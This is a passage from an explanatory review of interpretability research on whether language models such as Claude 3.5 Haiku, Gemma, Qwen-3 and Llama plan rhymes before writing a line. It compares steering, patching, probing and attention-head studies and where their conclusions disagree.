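Even without interference, "rabbit" was only the third most common ending. The graph suggests that the model had several candidates available at the newline, and that the words it then chose favoured one or another. It did not settle on "rabbit" before starting the line. About a third of the lines ended in "it", as in "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it". A graph traced back from "rabbit" can't show whether the model had planned those endings too.

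Suppressing "rabbit" nearly eliminated it as an ending. "Habit" had replaced it when the rest of the line was fixed, but here "habit" also fell, from 34% to 26%, a larger drop than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. "It" rose by ten percentage points. The model was writing the whole line, so it had other ways to complete the rhyme.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, one of the sample lines the model wrote was "The rabbit knew he really craved it". The word still appeared near the start of the line, which suggests that the features at the newline affect the ending more than the topic.

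In the "green" samples, some of the lines that didn't end in "green" had it earlier, as in "to him it looked green and not red". The injection must have made the word more likely in general as well as at the end, so the 73% may overstate how much of the effect came from planning.

Comparing the two "green" tests gives further evidence of backward planning. When the line had to begin "His hunger was like a starving", an injection at 15 times the maximum level produced the three endings with "green" listed above, with a combined probability of 41%. When the model could write the whole line, an injection at 5 times the maximum produced "green" in 73% of samples. The weaker injection had the greater effect because the model could lead up to the word, as in "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". A model that began working out the ending only at the last word would have written its usual opening,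 which "green" hardly fits, as the first test showed.

After the researchers suppressed the "it" rhyme, the endings varied, but the two most common were "blabber" and "grabber", which both contain the "ab" sound in "grab". The model may have relied on the features for that sound, which the researchers had not suppressed.

### Injecting "rabbit" and "green" into other poems

All the tests so far used one couplet. To see whether the result held more widely, the researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green" as a planned word in 25 randomly sampled poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, which is 35 out of 50 if each poem received both words.

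The model originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme. The model evidently didn't check the line's final sound and correct it, at least not with such a strong injection.

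Most of the new lines make sense up to the injected word. Of the four "rabbit" lines that the researchers print as examples, three introduce the animal with a comparison, as the original couplet did. One of these, about a bot named Claude, is "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". Another ends in "a timid hare", so either the count of successes included words with a similar meaning, or that poem was a success only for "green". The hare line also suggests that the injected feature represents the idea of a rabbit as well as the word, as one would expect of an ordinary "rabbit" feature.

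These injections show that the model's later computation can use a word represented at the newline to produce a line that leads to that word and ends with it. This worked with words the researchers chose and in poems on unrelated subjects, so the ability isn't limited to the carrot couplet.

Injection can't show that the model normally represents a planned word at the newline, because the researchers supplied the word in the 25 poems. A model that usually improvised might still follow a strong injected signal, because it has learned to make its text consistent with whatever its hidden states contain. Suppression is better evidence of normal operation, since it acts on features that were active without any interference. It changed the ending, the word "like" and the composition of the whole line, but Lindsey and colleagues report those results only for the carrot couplet.

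The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. For the other half, they suggest that the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or that the model may not have planned those lines. The first explanation is plausible because the transcoder fails to capture much of the model's computation. The 70% success rate for injected words doesn't show which explanation is right, because an injected word could steer a line the model hadn't planned. Other groups have since used the method, and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

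## Do other models choose a rhyme before they write the line?

Claude 3.5 Haiku is only one model, and a closed one, and the tests that suppressed its planned words covered a single couplet. Two groups have since looked for rhyme planning in open models, which anyone can download and alter. Maar and colleagues tested 23 of them and concluded that implicit planning is universal, appearing in models with as few as one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models and concluded that they plan little when completing couplets.

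Both papers appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Both cover Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group checked whether a second line leads up to its rhyme.

### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues wanted a test cheap enough to run on many models. They point out that training a cross-layer transcoder takes days on an expensive processor, even for a model of modest size. Maar put the whole study's computing costs at roughly $600 to $800 on Manifund, a site where donors fund research projects. Neel Nanda, who lightly supervised the project, commented there that it wouldn't be groundbreaking, but that it was good to confirm with simple techniques what others had found with very elaborate ones.

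The researchers chose ten rhyme families: "-ing", "-air", "-ip", "-oat", "-ird", "-ee", "-ight", "-ake", "-ow" and "-it". For each family, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines ending in a word with that sound. They used 85 of the lines to calculate steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. If most of the 85 ended in the same word, the vector might represent that word more than the sound, so the researchers replaced the most unbalanced sets with five lines ending in each of 17 words.

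To steer a model from rhyme family *A* to rhyme family *B*, they added this vector to a single hidden state:

*s* = *m* × (mean of *h* over lines in *B* − mean of *h* over lines in *A*)

where *h* is the hidden state at a chosen position and layer, and *m* is 1.5. With *m* set to 1, the vector would move the average "-ing" line exactly to where the average "-ight" line sits. Maar and colleagues say that this often works, but that 1.5 or 2 works more consistently, perhaps because a larger multiplier makes up for errors in the estimated vector.

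These changes are modest compared with those in the Haiku experiments, where the researchers had to push features to 10 or 15 times their usual activity. A change of 1.5 times the normal difference between two kinds of line is less likely to produce hidden states that the model would never reach by itself.

The 23 models came from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen-3 families. The researchers tested a base version of each model and a version further trained by its developer to follow instructions, except for Qwen-3 32B, which they tested in only one version. They steered between 20 pairs of rhyme families and sampled 50 second lines for each of the 20 test lines, making 1,000 couplets per pair. For each model and pair, they reported the layer and position where steering worked best. Choosing the best of many settings probably makes steering look a little more effective than it is.

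Without steering, larger models generally rhymed more often than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned versions more often than base versions. The model family also mattered, since the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with one billion parameters rhymed slightly more often than the instruction-tuned Qwen-3 with eight billion.

With steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the old one. Steering clearly worked less well only in the two models that were worst at rhyming, the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B.

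The models split words into tokens differently, which could have affected these results. If all the words in a rhyme family ended in the same token, the vector might only have swapped one token for another. But half to three quarters of the rhyming words were single tokens, depending on the model family. When the researchers kept only test lines whose last word was a single token in every model, the results barely changed.

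Maar and colleagues treat the success of steering as evidence of forward planning. In most of the models, however, steering worked best at the last word of the first line. Steering there would also change the rhyme in a model that used that word to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. Ma and Rui later found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, where patching or steering at the last word changed the rhyme but doing so at the newline had almost no effect. The case for planning in most of these models therefore depends on evidence from the words between the end of the first line and the rhyme.

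### From "wing" to "light"

In the couplet about the bird's wing, steering Gemma 2 9B from "-ing" to "-ight" changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues compared the model's scores for "where" and "bathed", the first words that differ. Without steering, "where" scored 14.5 higher on a logarithmic scale, which made it about two million times as probable as "bathed". With steering, "bathed" scored 3.4 higher, which made it about 30 times as probable as "where". The researchers steered at the newline here, which works in only a few of the models but gives stronger evidence of planning than steering at "wing".

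A shift this large isn't typical. The researchers picked mid-line positions where steering strongly changed the model's predictions, and "where" had a much bigger lead than its counterparts in the other three couplets they analysed, which had unsteered leads between 2.6 and 4.9.

The steered lines also vary in how well the words before the rhyme lead up to it. One couplet begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". The model's usual second line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick", but with steering towards "-ain" the usual ending became "enduring sun and rain". "Sun and" leads naturally to "rain". Another couplet begins "He stubbed his toe, a striking pain" and continues "Now he's laid upon the floor, in vain". With steering towards "-ick", the usual ending became "quite sick". The word before the rhyme changed from "in" to "quite", but "quite" could come before almost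 any adjective, so it does little to prepare for "sick".

To measure changes like these across many couplets, Maar and colleagues had each model reread couplets it had written without steering. At every token in the second line, they compared the model's next-token predictions with and without the vector. They counted the positions where the most probable token changed, and those where the probabilities differed by more than a fixed amount. Larger and instruction-tuned models generally had more of both. Model size had much less effect on how early in the line the first change came.

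Steering one couplet from "-ee" to "-ight" changed Gemma 3 27B's top prediction after the first word, "Now", from "it" to "all". The new rhyme may already have been influencing the line, although nothing about "all" makes a word ending in "-ight" more likely. These measures show when the steering vector begins to affect the text, but not whether the text leads up to a rhyme.

### Refilling the last word

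The regeneration test measures preparation for the rhyme more directly. Maar and colleagues had the model regenerate the last word of a couplet's second line without seeing the first line, then counted how often the new word belonged to the original couplet's rhyme family.

For the bird couplet, the model would get only "Soaring above bathed in a golden". "Light" is an obvious ending, even to a reader who doesn't know the line should rhyme. Given "Soaring above where true joy will", the model might choose "sing", but it could as easily choose "reign" or "be".

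Some refilled words will fall into the correct family by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers counted how often each model's refilled words fell into each of the other nine families and averaged the counts. If the rhyme had no effect on the second lines, the correct family should come up about as often as any other.

The correct family came up more often than this in all 23 models, and rates tended to be higher in larger and instruction-tuned models. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. In Gemma 3 27B, this held for individual rhyme families as well as on average. By this measure, a steered line leads to the new rhyme better than an ordinary line written for a different rhyme does.

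Part of this result could come from subject matter, which an averaged vector carries along with sound. Many "-ight" words, such as "night", "light" and "bright", relate to light or darkness, so the vector could steer the model to write about golden skies. "Light" would then be a likely ending even without a plan to rhyme. Using many final words makes it less likely that one word dominates the vector, but it doesn't remove a meaning that the words share. Families like "-ip" and "-it" are better test cases because their words are less related in meaning.

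Maar and colleagues also steered Gemma 2 9B with a method that relies less on averages. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network similar to a transcoder except that it reconstructs hidden states. One of its features responded to words rhyming with "night" and another to words rhyming with "deep". They took the difference between the directions of these two features and added it at the newline after "In silence, the strongest hearts sometimes softly weep". The second line ended in the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. Some of the lines were about darkness, but one was "For losses unseen, yet felt with all their might", which suggests that the sound itself was having an effect. However, the experiment used only one first line, and it measured only whether the second line ended in the new rhyme, not how well the earlier words led to that ending.

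The higher scores of larger models are also hard to interpret because those models rhyme better to begin with. A model that often doesn't rhyme when asked will write fewer lines that lead to a rhyme, so it will score lower on the regeneration test even if it plans whenever it does rhyme. The same applies to base models, which aren't trained to follow requests. Maar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may strengthen planning, but their results would also be expected if tuning mainly made the models rhyme more consistently.

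All the measures of planning were positively correlated with rhyming ability, but the correlations were weaker in cases where a model rhymed reliably. In particular, models that began to adjust the line earlier didn't necessarily rhyme better. Sometimes a model produced a suitable rhyming word before the line had reached a natural end.

The regeneration test also can't show when the model began preparing for the rhyme. A model could write most of a line without regard to the rhyme, then choose "in the" because it planned to end on "night". The test would still count the line as leading to "night", just as it would if the model had planned the rhyme from the start.

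### Changing the rhyme in Qwen-3

For their study of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, including coming of age, betrayal and animals. Using new lines made the models less likely to recite memorised couplets. Each model, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, then wrote the next line, always choosing the most probable token.

A pair of words counted as a perfect rhyme if a pronouncing dictionary showed that the vowel and final consonants matched, and as an assonant rhyme if only the vowel did. One first line was "Two hearts entwined where vows take root". Qwen-3 14B wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", which is a perfect rhyme. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote "A love that time cannot undo", where only the vowel matches. The smallest model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing", which doesn't rhyme. Overall, Qwen-3 14B produced perfect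 rhymes about 60% of the time and assonant rhymes about 80% of the time.

Hanna and Ameisen steered with transcoder features instead of an average over many lines, which let them target sound more precisely. Qwen-3 often represents the end of a word like "stayed" with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant. The researchers found such features automatically by looking for ones that responded most strongly to a variety of short tokens with the same opening vowel or the same closing consonant. They judged that this method found relatively few wrong features but missed a fair number of right ones.

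For each couplet, they randomly picked another couplet with a different rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the activity of the original rhyme features by −3 and added the other couplet's rhyme features at 7 times their original activity. They found these two values by trial and error.

The two largest models that Hanna and Ameisen steered, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% when assonant rhymes counted. They point out that 40% isn't so low, since the models normally rhyme only about 60% of the time. However, that normal rate covers all the first lines, while they steered only couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly, so steering probably falls further short of normal performance than the two figures suggest. The search for rhyme features also missed some, which would have kept pushing the model towards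 the old rhyme.

The steering also changed the words before the rhyme. To check that this wasn't just ordinary variation between attempts, Hanna and Ameisen counted the tokens that the original and steered lines shared before they first differed. They compared this with lines that the model wrote without steering but with some randomness in its choices. Steering changed the line earlier than randomness did in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

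### Giving the model its old line back

To test whether the new words led to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one. They put each shortened line after the couplet's first line and had the model supply the missing word, once with steering on and once with it off.

With steering on, the models for the most part produced the new rhyme about as often after the original line as after the steered line. If they had chosen the words in the steered line to lead to that rhyme, it should have come up less often after the original line. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the models had no strong backward planning.

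With steering off, the model returned to the old rhyme about 60% of the time after the steered line, but nearly always after the original one. Hanna and Ameisen warn that their choice of couplets inflates the second figure, so it is not much evidence that the original line was better at leading to its own rhyme. They had selected couplets that the model had rhymed successfully, and a model that always takes its most probable token should produce the same ending again given the same text.

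The two largest models did show some sign of backward planning. After the steered line, they produced the new rhyme somewhat more often than after the original line, and they returned to the old rhyme less often than smaller models did. Hanna and Ameisen say these results trend in the right direction, but they consider the evidence for backward planning mostly negative.

### Why the results differ

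Both groups removed the last word of a line and had the model replace it, but they did so under very different conditions.

| | Regeneration test, 23 models | Line-swapping test, Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the missing word | Second line only | Both lines |
| Steering while the model fills the gap | Off | On, then off |
| Standard of comparison | How often lines written for other rhymes end in this one | The model's original line for the same couplet |
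| Couplets included | All, rhymed or not | Only those the model had rhymed |
| Source of the new rhyme | Average of 85 lines | Features from one other couplet |

The first two rows probably matter most. In Hanna and Ameisen's main comparison, the first line is still in the model's context, and the steering at the end of that line still supplies the new rhyme. The model can therefore produce a rhyming word even if nothing in the second line prepared for it. If the steered line ended "bathed in a golden" and the original ended "where true joy will", the model might rhyme after both because the "-ight" sound is readily available. The steered line's words could then have prepared for the rhyme without making much difference to the score.

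Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model can't look back at the rhyme. This makes their test more sensitive, because even a slight tendency of the second line to lead to "light" can show up. It may also make preparation seem more important than it is, because a model that normally relies on looking back could still pass if a small fraction of its lines happened to lead to the right rhyme.

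But the help from the first line can't fully explain Hanna and Ameisen's result. Steering succeeded in only about 40% of cases, which left plenty of room for a well-prepared line to improve the score. In many of the failures, however, steering may never have given the model a new rhyme to prepare for, and including those lines would hide any preparation in the rest. Comparing only the couplets in which steering worked would give a clearer answer.

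The source of the steering may also have contributed. Hanna and Ameisen steered with sound features, which probably carried less subject matter than an average over whole lines, so their steered lines were less likely to suit the new rhyme through meaning alone. The vector's meaning can't explain the results Maar and colleagues got without steering, but the subject of the first line could have a similar influence there.

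Finally, the groups set different standards. Maar and colleagues looked for preparation above the level expected by chance, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the steered line was better than the original at producing the new rhyme, with everything else the same. A model that prepared its lines weakly could easily meet the first standard but not the second.

Maar and colleagues' Qwen-3 results are closer to Hanna and Ameisen's than the two groups' conclusions suggest. Both groups changed the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line, and in both cases this also changed the middle of the second line. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, Maar and colleagues found refilled rhymes above chance, while Hanna and Ameisen found a slight advantage for the steered line. Maar and colleagues also found that planning is weaker in small models, which they describe as consistent with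 Hanna and Ameisen's findings.

These findings fit a model that chooses most of its line without regard to the rhyme and starts preparing for the rhyme near the end. Hanna and Ameisen found some direct evidence of this in Qwen-3 14B. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word was active shortly before that word. For example, a feature for "night" was active before "in the night". They suspect that the model uses such features to plan short phrases but not whole lines. A line that ended this way would do well on the regeneration test, because "in the" makes "night" more likely.

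"Universal" is therefore a fair description of the modest finding that, in every model Maar and colleagues tested, second lines tended to lead to their rhymes more often than chance would predict. But the evidence for Qwen-3 doesn't support the stronger claim that all of these models choose a rhyme before they begin the line. Running the regeneration test on Hanna and Ameisen's steered lines, with the first line removed, would be a direct way to settle the disagreement. If the new rhyme still came up more often than it did after the original lines, the steered words would be leading to it, and the steering would be less likely to have brought in a related meaning.

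### A sound or a word?

Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to plan specific words, such as "rabbit" and "habit". Most of the evidence from open models is about rhyme families instead, and a model could plan a rhyme in "-ight" without having chosen between "night" and "light".

Maar and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write first lines that strongly suggested either "night" or "light" as the next rhyme, 20 for each word. They kept only the lines after which the model chose the intended word at least 80% of the time, which left a handful for each. From these they calculated a vector for steering between the two words. Because "night" and "light" rhyme with the same words, the vector should change which word the model chooses without changing the rhyme sound.

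The researchers added the steering vector at the newline after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight" and sampled 500 versions of the second line. Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, less than they could achieve when steering rhyme families. They report similar results from other experiments of this kind.

The weaker effect suggests that these models often represent a rhyme sound at the end of the first line and choose the word later. It could also mean that the vector was poor, since it came from very few lines and had to separate two words that appear in similar poems. Maar and colleagues think that planning for a specific word may emerge as models get larger, which would fit the difference between the two Gemma models and the stronger result in Haiku. Their plan on Manifund included Llama 3.3 70B, which would have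 tested this further, but the largest model in the published study has 32 billion parameters.

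## Where is the rhyme held, and how does it reach the end of the line?

A language model trained only on text has no audio to learn from, and spelling is a poor guide to sound. For example, "fright" rhymes with "bite" but not with "freight". To complete a couplet, the model has to work out how the first line's last word sounds and use that information many tokens later. It could look back at the word each time it needs the sound, or it could copy the sound information to the newline token before starting the second line and read it from there. Researchers have found both methods, in different models.

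### How a model represents sound

McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, studied how Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, represents pronunciation. They first trained a linear probe on the model's embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token before the first layer, to predict which of 44 English speech sounds a word contains. The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% for the same kind of probe trained on random vectors.

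They then tested whether the model uses this information. They asked it for words that rhyme with a given word, and changed that word's embedding by

*E*′ = *E* + *c*(*μ* − *ξ*)

where *E* is the original embedding, *ξ* is the probe's direction for the word's vowel, *μ* is its direction for a different vowel, and *c* sets the strength. In one example they moved "leet" towards the vowel in "let". As they increased *c*, the model's suggestions tended to switch to words with the new vowel.

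Only attention can carry the information from the word to the position where the model writes a rhyme. Each layer's attention consists of many heads, which differ in how much they draw on each earlier position and what they copy from it. McLaughlin and colleagues patched the heads one at a time between a prompt asking for rhymes with "clean" and one asking for rhymes with "track". On a scale where 1 means the model's preference between "keen" and "back" switched completely, one head in layer 12 scored 0.48. The next best component scored 0.19, and the average was 0.002.

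That head attends to the word that needs a rhyme. When the researchers converted its output into token scores, the top tokens sounded like that word but came from several scripts. For "clean", they included a Hindi token pronounced "een". The head therefore seems to copy something closer to sound than to spelling. Two other heads in layer 14 act as backups. The model stopped producing rhymes as single tokens only when the researchers disabled all three heads, and leaving any one intact restored its normal behaviour.

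None of this requires planning, because the rhyme is the next word the model writes. A model that improvised would need the same mechanisms at the end of a couplet. Evidence of planning would have to show that the rhyme sound, or a word with that sound, has an effect before that point.

### What probes find at the newline

Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and let each model under study write its own. They then trained probes on each model's hidden state at a single position and layer to predict the rhyme word the model had written, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing.

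In the largest models, the probes did far better at the first line's last word and at the newline than at any position in the second line. Accuracy was therefore higher at the positions furthest from the rhyme, whereas on ordinary text it falls as the target gets further away. The result at the last word is unsurprising because that word determines the rhyme, but the result at the newline needs more explanation.

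To compare models, Ma and Rui measured how much better the probe did at the newline than at the first token of the second line, using the layer where this gap was largest. In Gemma 3, the gap grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, no model with up to eight billion parameters had a gap clearly above zero, but the largest model in each family did.

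These results alone don't establish that language models start storing the rhyme at the newline as they grow, because the newline could contain the rhyme simply by attending to the word just before it. Patching can show whether the rhyme information there has any effect.

### Only one of the models uses the rhyme there

For the patching experiments, Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts that differed in one word. In one pair, the prompts begin "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear", and both continue with "and hoped that". The researchers ran the first prompt, replaced a hidden state with the matching one from the second, sampled 20 completions, and counted how many rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear".

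The other pairs were doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, and grief and pain. These are near-synonyms, so replacing one with the other changes the sound but leaves the subject of the poem much the same. This is an advantage over steering with an average of many lines. But the prompts supply the first few words of the second line, so the experiment can't show whether a patch would have changed those words.

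In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word worked well in the early layers. Its effect dropped sharply around layer 30, just as patching the newline began to work. Ma and Rui call this crossover a handoff. At layer 33, patching the newline produced the new rhyme in 63% of samples (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%).

The crossover makes sense if the newline copies the rhyme from the last word at about layer 30. Changing the last word before that layer also changes the rhyme the newline will copy, but changing it afterward is too late because the newline already has the old rhyme.

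Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B showed no handoff. Patching the last word was highly effective across their layers, while patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer. Patching every layer at once gave the same contrast. The table shows how often patching every layer produced the new rhyme in the smallest, a medium-sized and the largest model of each family.

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
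|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

A probe can read the rhyme at the newline in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but replacing it there almost never changes what they write. The models might still use the newline as a secondary source. A newline patch leaves the original rhyme in place at "fright", so if a model uses that word first, a conflicting newline would have no effect. However, there is no sign that the newline normally decides the rhyme in these models.

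The Gemma result rests on only five pairs of prompts. The success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, and choosing the best layer will have raised the 63% somewhat. The 67% in the table doesn't depend on choosing a layer, but it comes from the same five pairs. Ma and Rui also steered the three largest models between ten rhyme families, using 100 lines per family to compute the vectors and 20 others for testing. Steering at the newline worked in 85% to 95% of cases in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma 3 27B, and again did almost nothing in the other two models. The evidence for the newline site in Gemma 3 27B therefore seems solid, though the patching experiment measures the strength of its effect only roughly.

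Replacing the last word's hidden state with zeros, or with one from a sentence about the weather, tested whether any disturbance would produce the new rhyme. It almost never did. These checks covered only the last word. For the newline, the best control is the comma beside it, which Gemma's tokenizer treats as a separate token. Patching the comma had almost no effect in Gemma 3 27B.

Maar and colleagues found a similar split when they steered 23 models. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. It worked in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, so instruction tuning can't be what creates the newline site. Size alone can't explain it either, because Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 70B are larger than Gemma 2 9B but apparently lack such a site. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has one, since changing features at the newline changed the rhyme. Nobody has yet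 explained what these three models have in common.

### The route from the last word to the newline

Ma and Rui then searched layers 27 to 45 of Gemma 3 27B for the attention heads that bring the rhyme to the newline. Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by how much the newline attended to the last word through each of them. Three heads attended to that word almost exclusively, with weights between 0.95 and 0.99. Replacing the outputs of all three still did almost nothing, but replacing those of the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme in 46% of samples. As in the small Llama model, some of the heads may duplicate one another, so the ones left unchanged can still deliver the original rhyme.

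A stricter test, called path patching, isolates the route from the last word through the five chosen heads to the newline. In a first run, the researchers changed only the hidden state of the last word and recorded what each head then wrote at the newline. In a second run, they used the original prompt but inserted the recorded outputs of those five heads. The model produced the new rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the rate they got by replacing the newline's whole hidden state at the best layer.

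Using randomly chosen heads or a control set based on the comma never produced the new rhyme, and neither did replacing the outputs of feed-forward networks at the newline. This is good evidence that attention carries the rhyme to the newline and that the selected heads are an important part of the route.

The 90% figure is less certain. It compares two rates from the same five pairs of prompts, and its confidence interval extends past 100%. The researchers also tried sets of different sizes, and five heads worked best. The rate fell to 32% when they used the top 15. Other rhymes might rely on a somewhat different set of heads.

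### The route from the newline to the second line

Once the rhyme is held at the newline, the model still has to use it when writing the second line. Maar and colleagues studied how this happens in Gemma 2 9B. They steered the model at the newline in layer 27 and looked for attention heads that picked up the change. Two stood out, L30H3 in layer 30 and L31H15 in layer 31.

To measure the importance of these heads, the researchers chose a point near the middle of the second line where steering strongly changed the next word. They recorded the two heads' outputs with steering on, then turned steering off, inserted only those outputs, and measured how much of the change in the model's preference returned. For example, when the first line was "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model normally wrote "enduring every trick" in the second. Steering made "sun", as in "sun and rain",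 more likely than "every" after "enduring", and inserting the two heads' outputs alone reproduced 89% of that shift.

In the other three couplets they analysed, the heads reproduced 93%, 66% and 59%. In the 66% couplet, which began "Mountains stand. As ancient guardians of majestic height", the two heads weakened the model's preference for its original wording, whereas full steering reversed it. All four couplets were chosen for their strong response, so they show that the heads can carry the rhyme, but not how much the heads usually matter.

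Still, these results concern words before the rhyme. A head that supplied the sound only for the last word would affect "rain" but not "sun". L30H3 and L31H15 attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline throughout the second line, but they contribute much to the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end. The feed-forward networks in layers 30 to 39 then turn what the heads supply into predictions of particular words.

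The two studies cover successive halves of the path in different models. In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui identified attention heads that move rhyme information to the newline. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified heads that move it from the newline and the last word into the second line. One could reasonably expect both models to have both halves, but neither study traced the complete path in a single model.

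### How Qwen-3 looks back

Qwen-3 appears not to use the newline. Hanna and Ameisen traced how the 14-billion-parameter model completed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of planning when it started the second line. Near the end of that line, it activated features that normally respond a few tokens before a line of text ends. These features caused the model to attend to the end of the first line, which has its own end-of-line features. Attention then copied the sound of "stayed" into the second line, where it led to "laid".

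An attribution graph can't establish the middle step, because it takes attention patterns as given. The researchers tested it with interventions, using couplets the models had rhymed correctly. Early in the second line, they multiplied the features for an approaching line end by 5. All but the smallest model then wrote a rhyme more than two tokens sooner than usual. Sometimes the models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Multiplying the same features by −5 reduced the rhyming rate to below 20% in the larger models, though the text stayed fluent. Suppressing the end-of-line features at the end of the first line had a similar effect.

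Next, they identified the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they suppressed the features for an approaching line end. Redirecting only those heads' attention to the start of the text also made the models rhyme much less often. The effect was weaker than when they suppressed the features, so some of the influence probably passes through other heads.

This circuit is close to what we would expect in an improvising model. The model detects that a rhyme is due, finds the word it must rhyme with, and copies the sound. The circuit also fits the patching results for Qwen3, where the last word of the first line controls the rhyme and the newline doesn't. Some preparation is still possible, because the model retrieves the sound slightly before it writes the rhyme.

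### Whether the stored rhyme is a sound or a word

The Qwen-3 circuit mostly copies sounds. Evidence from Gemma 2 9B also suggests that the model represents the rhyme as a sound. Maar and colleagues found a feature in that model that responds to words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with "-ight" rhymes, the feature was also active at the newline after the first line, but not at the one after the second.

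Both lines end in an "-ight" word, so if the signal at the newline were only spillover from that word, it should appear after both lines, but it appears only where another rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to "-ight" words but isn't active at the newline after them, which fits with newline steering not working in that model.

A model with a feature for a rhyme family could still hold a plan for a particular word elsewhere in its hidden state. But Maar and colleagues had only limited success in steering between "night" and "light" at the newline. Ma and Rui's patching can't show whether Gemma 3 27B plans a particular word, because they counted any word with the new rhyme as a success. Their probes did predict particular words, but a probe could do that by combining the rhyme sound with the subject of the first line.

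In these models, the newline probably represents the "-ight" sound more strongly than any one word. The clearest case of stored words is still Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline.

### Does a successful intervention show only that the model looks back?

In Ma and Rui's pairs, only the last word of the first line differs. Replacing that word's hidden states in every layer therefore gives later positions nearly the same information as changing the word to "fear" in the prompt. Any model that can rhyme should then rhyme with "fear", whether it plans its lines or improvises them.

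The rates for the last word in the table therefore mostly reflect how well each model rhymes. This probably explains why they rise from 1% to 76% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. Steering at the last word has the same problem, because success there shows only that the sound of the last word influences the rhyme, which was almost certain already.

A model that looks back at "fright" for the rhyme could still be planning. It could attend to "fright" throughout the second line and favour words that make an "-ight" ending easier, which would prepare for the rhyme without moving information about it to the newline. Evidence that the model attends to "fright" only once the line is nearly finished would count against planning.

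The line-swapping test by Hanna and Ameisen provides some evidence that the earlier words in a line don't tie Qwen-3 models strongly to one rhyme. Most of the models performed only slightly worse after a late change of rhyme.

Patching the newline is largely different from editing the prompt. When Ma and Rui patch the newline in Gemma 3 27B, "fright" is still in the text and its hidden states are unchanged, yet the model tends to rhyme with "fear". Editing the prompt wouldn't create this conflict between the text and the newline. The model copied the rhyme to the newline before it needed to write a rhyming word, and it must have a way of reading the rhyme from there.

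A second objection is that an intervention may work best at a position because changes there strongly affect the output, not because the model makes its decision there. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first reported that two small open models had a planning site like Haiku's. A later correction explained that the intervention had worked at the last token before the rhyme, not at the newline. There, a feature that promotes a word can directly raise that word's probability.

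*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) followed this up in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Random features also had their greatest effect at the last token before the rhyme, which confirms that interventions in general work well there. In 703 of 720 samples, injecting a feature for a word at the newline made the model begin the next line with that word, and the rhyme at the end didn't change.

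The objection is weaker for the newline sites in larger models, because the newline comes several tokens before the rhyme. Jacopin's injections show that a feature placed there can easily affect only the next word. In Haiku, by contrast, injecting "green" at the newline usually put the word at the end of the line. The comparison isn't exact, because Jacopin selected features by the words they promote as output, while the features in the Haiku study came from tracing a completed rhyme.

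Jacopin also ran a test without using features, replacing the newline's whole hidden state, in every layer, with one from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This agrees with Ma and Rui's finding that the newline has almost no influence in small models.

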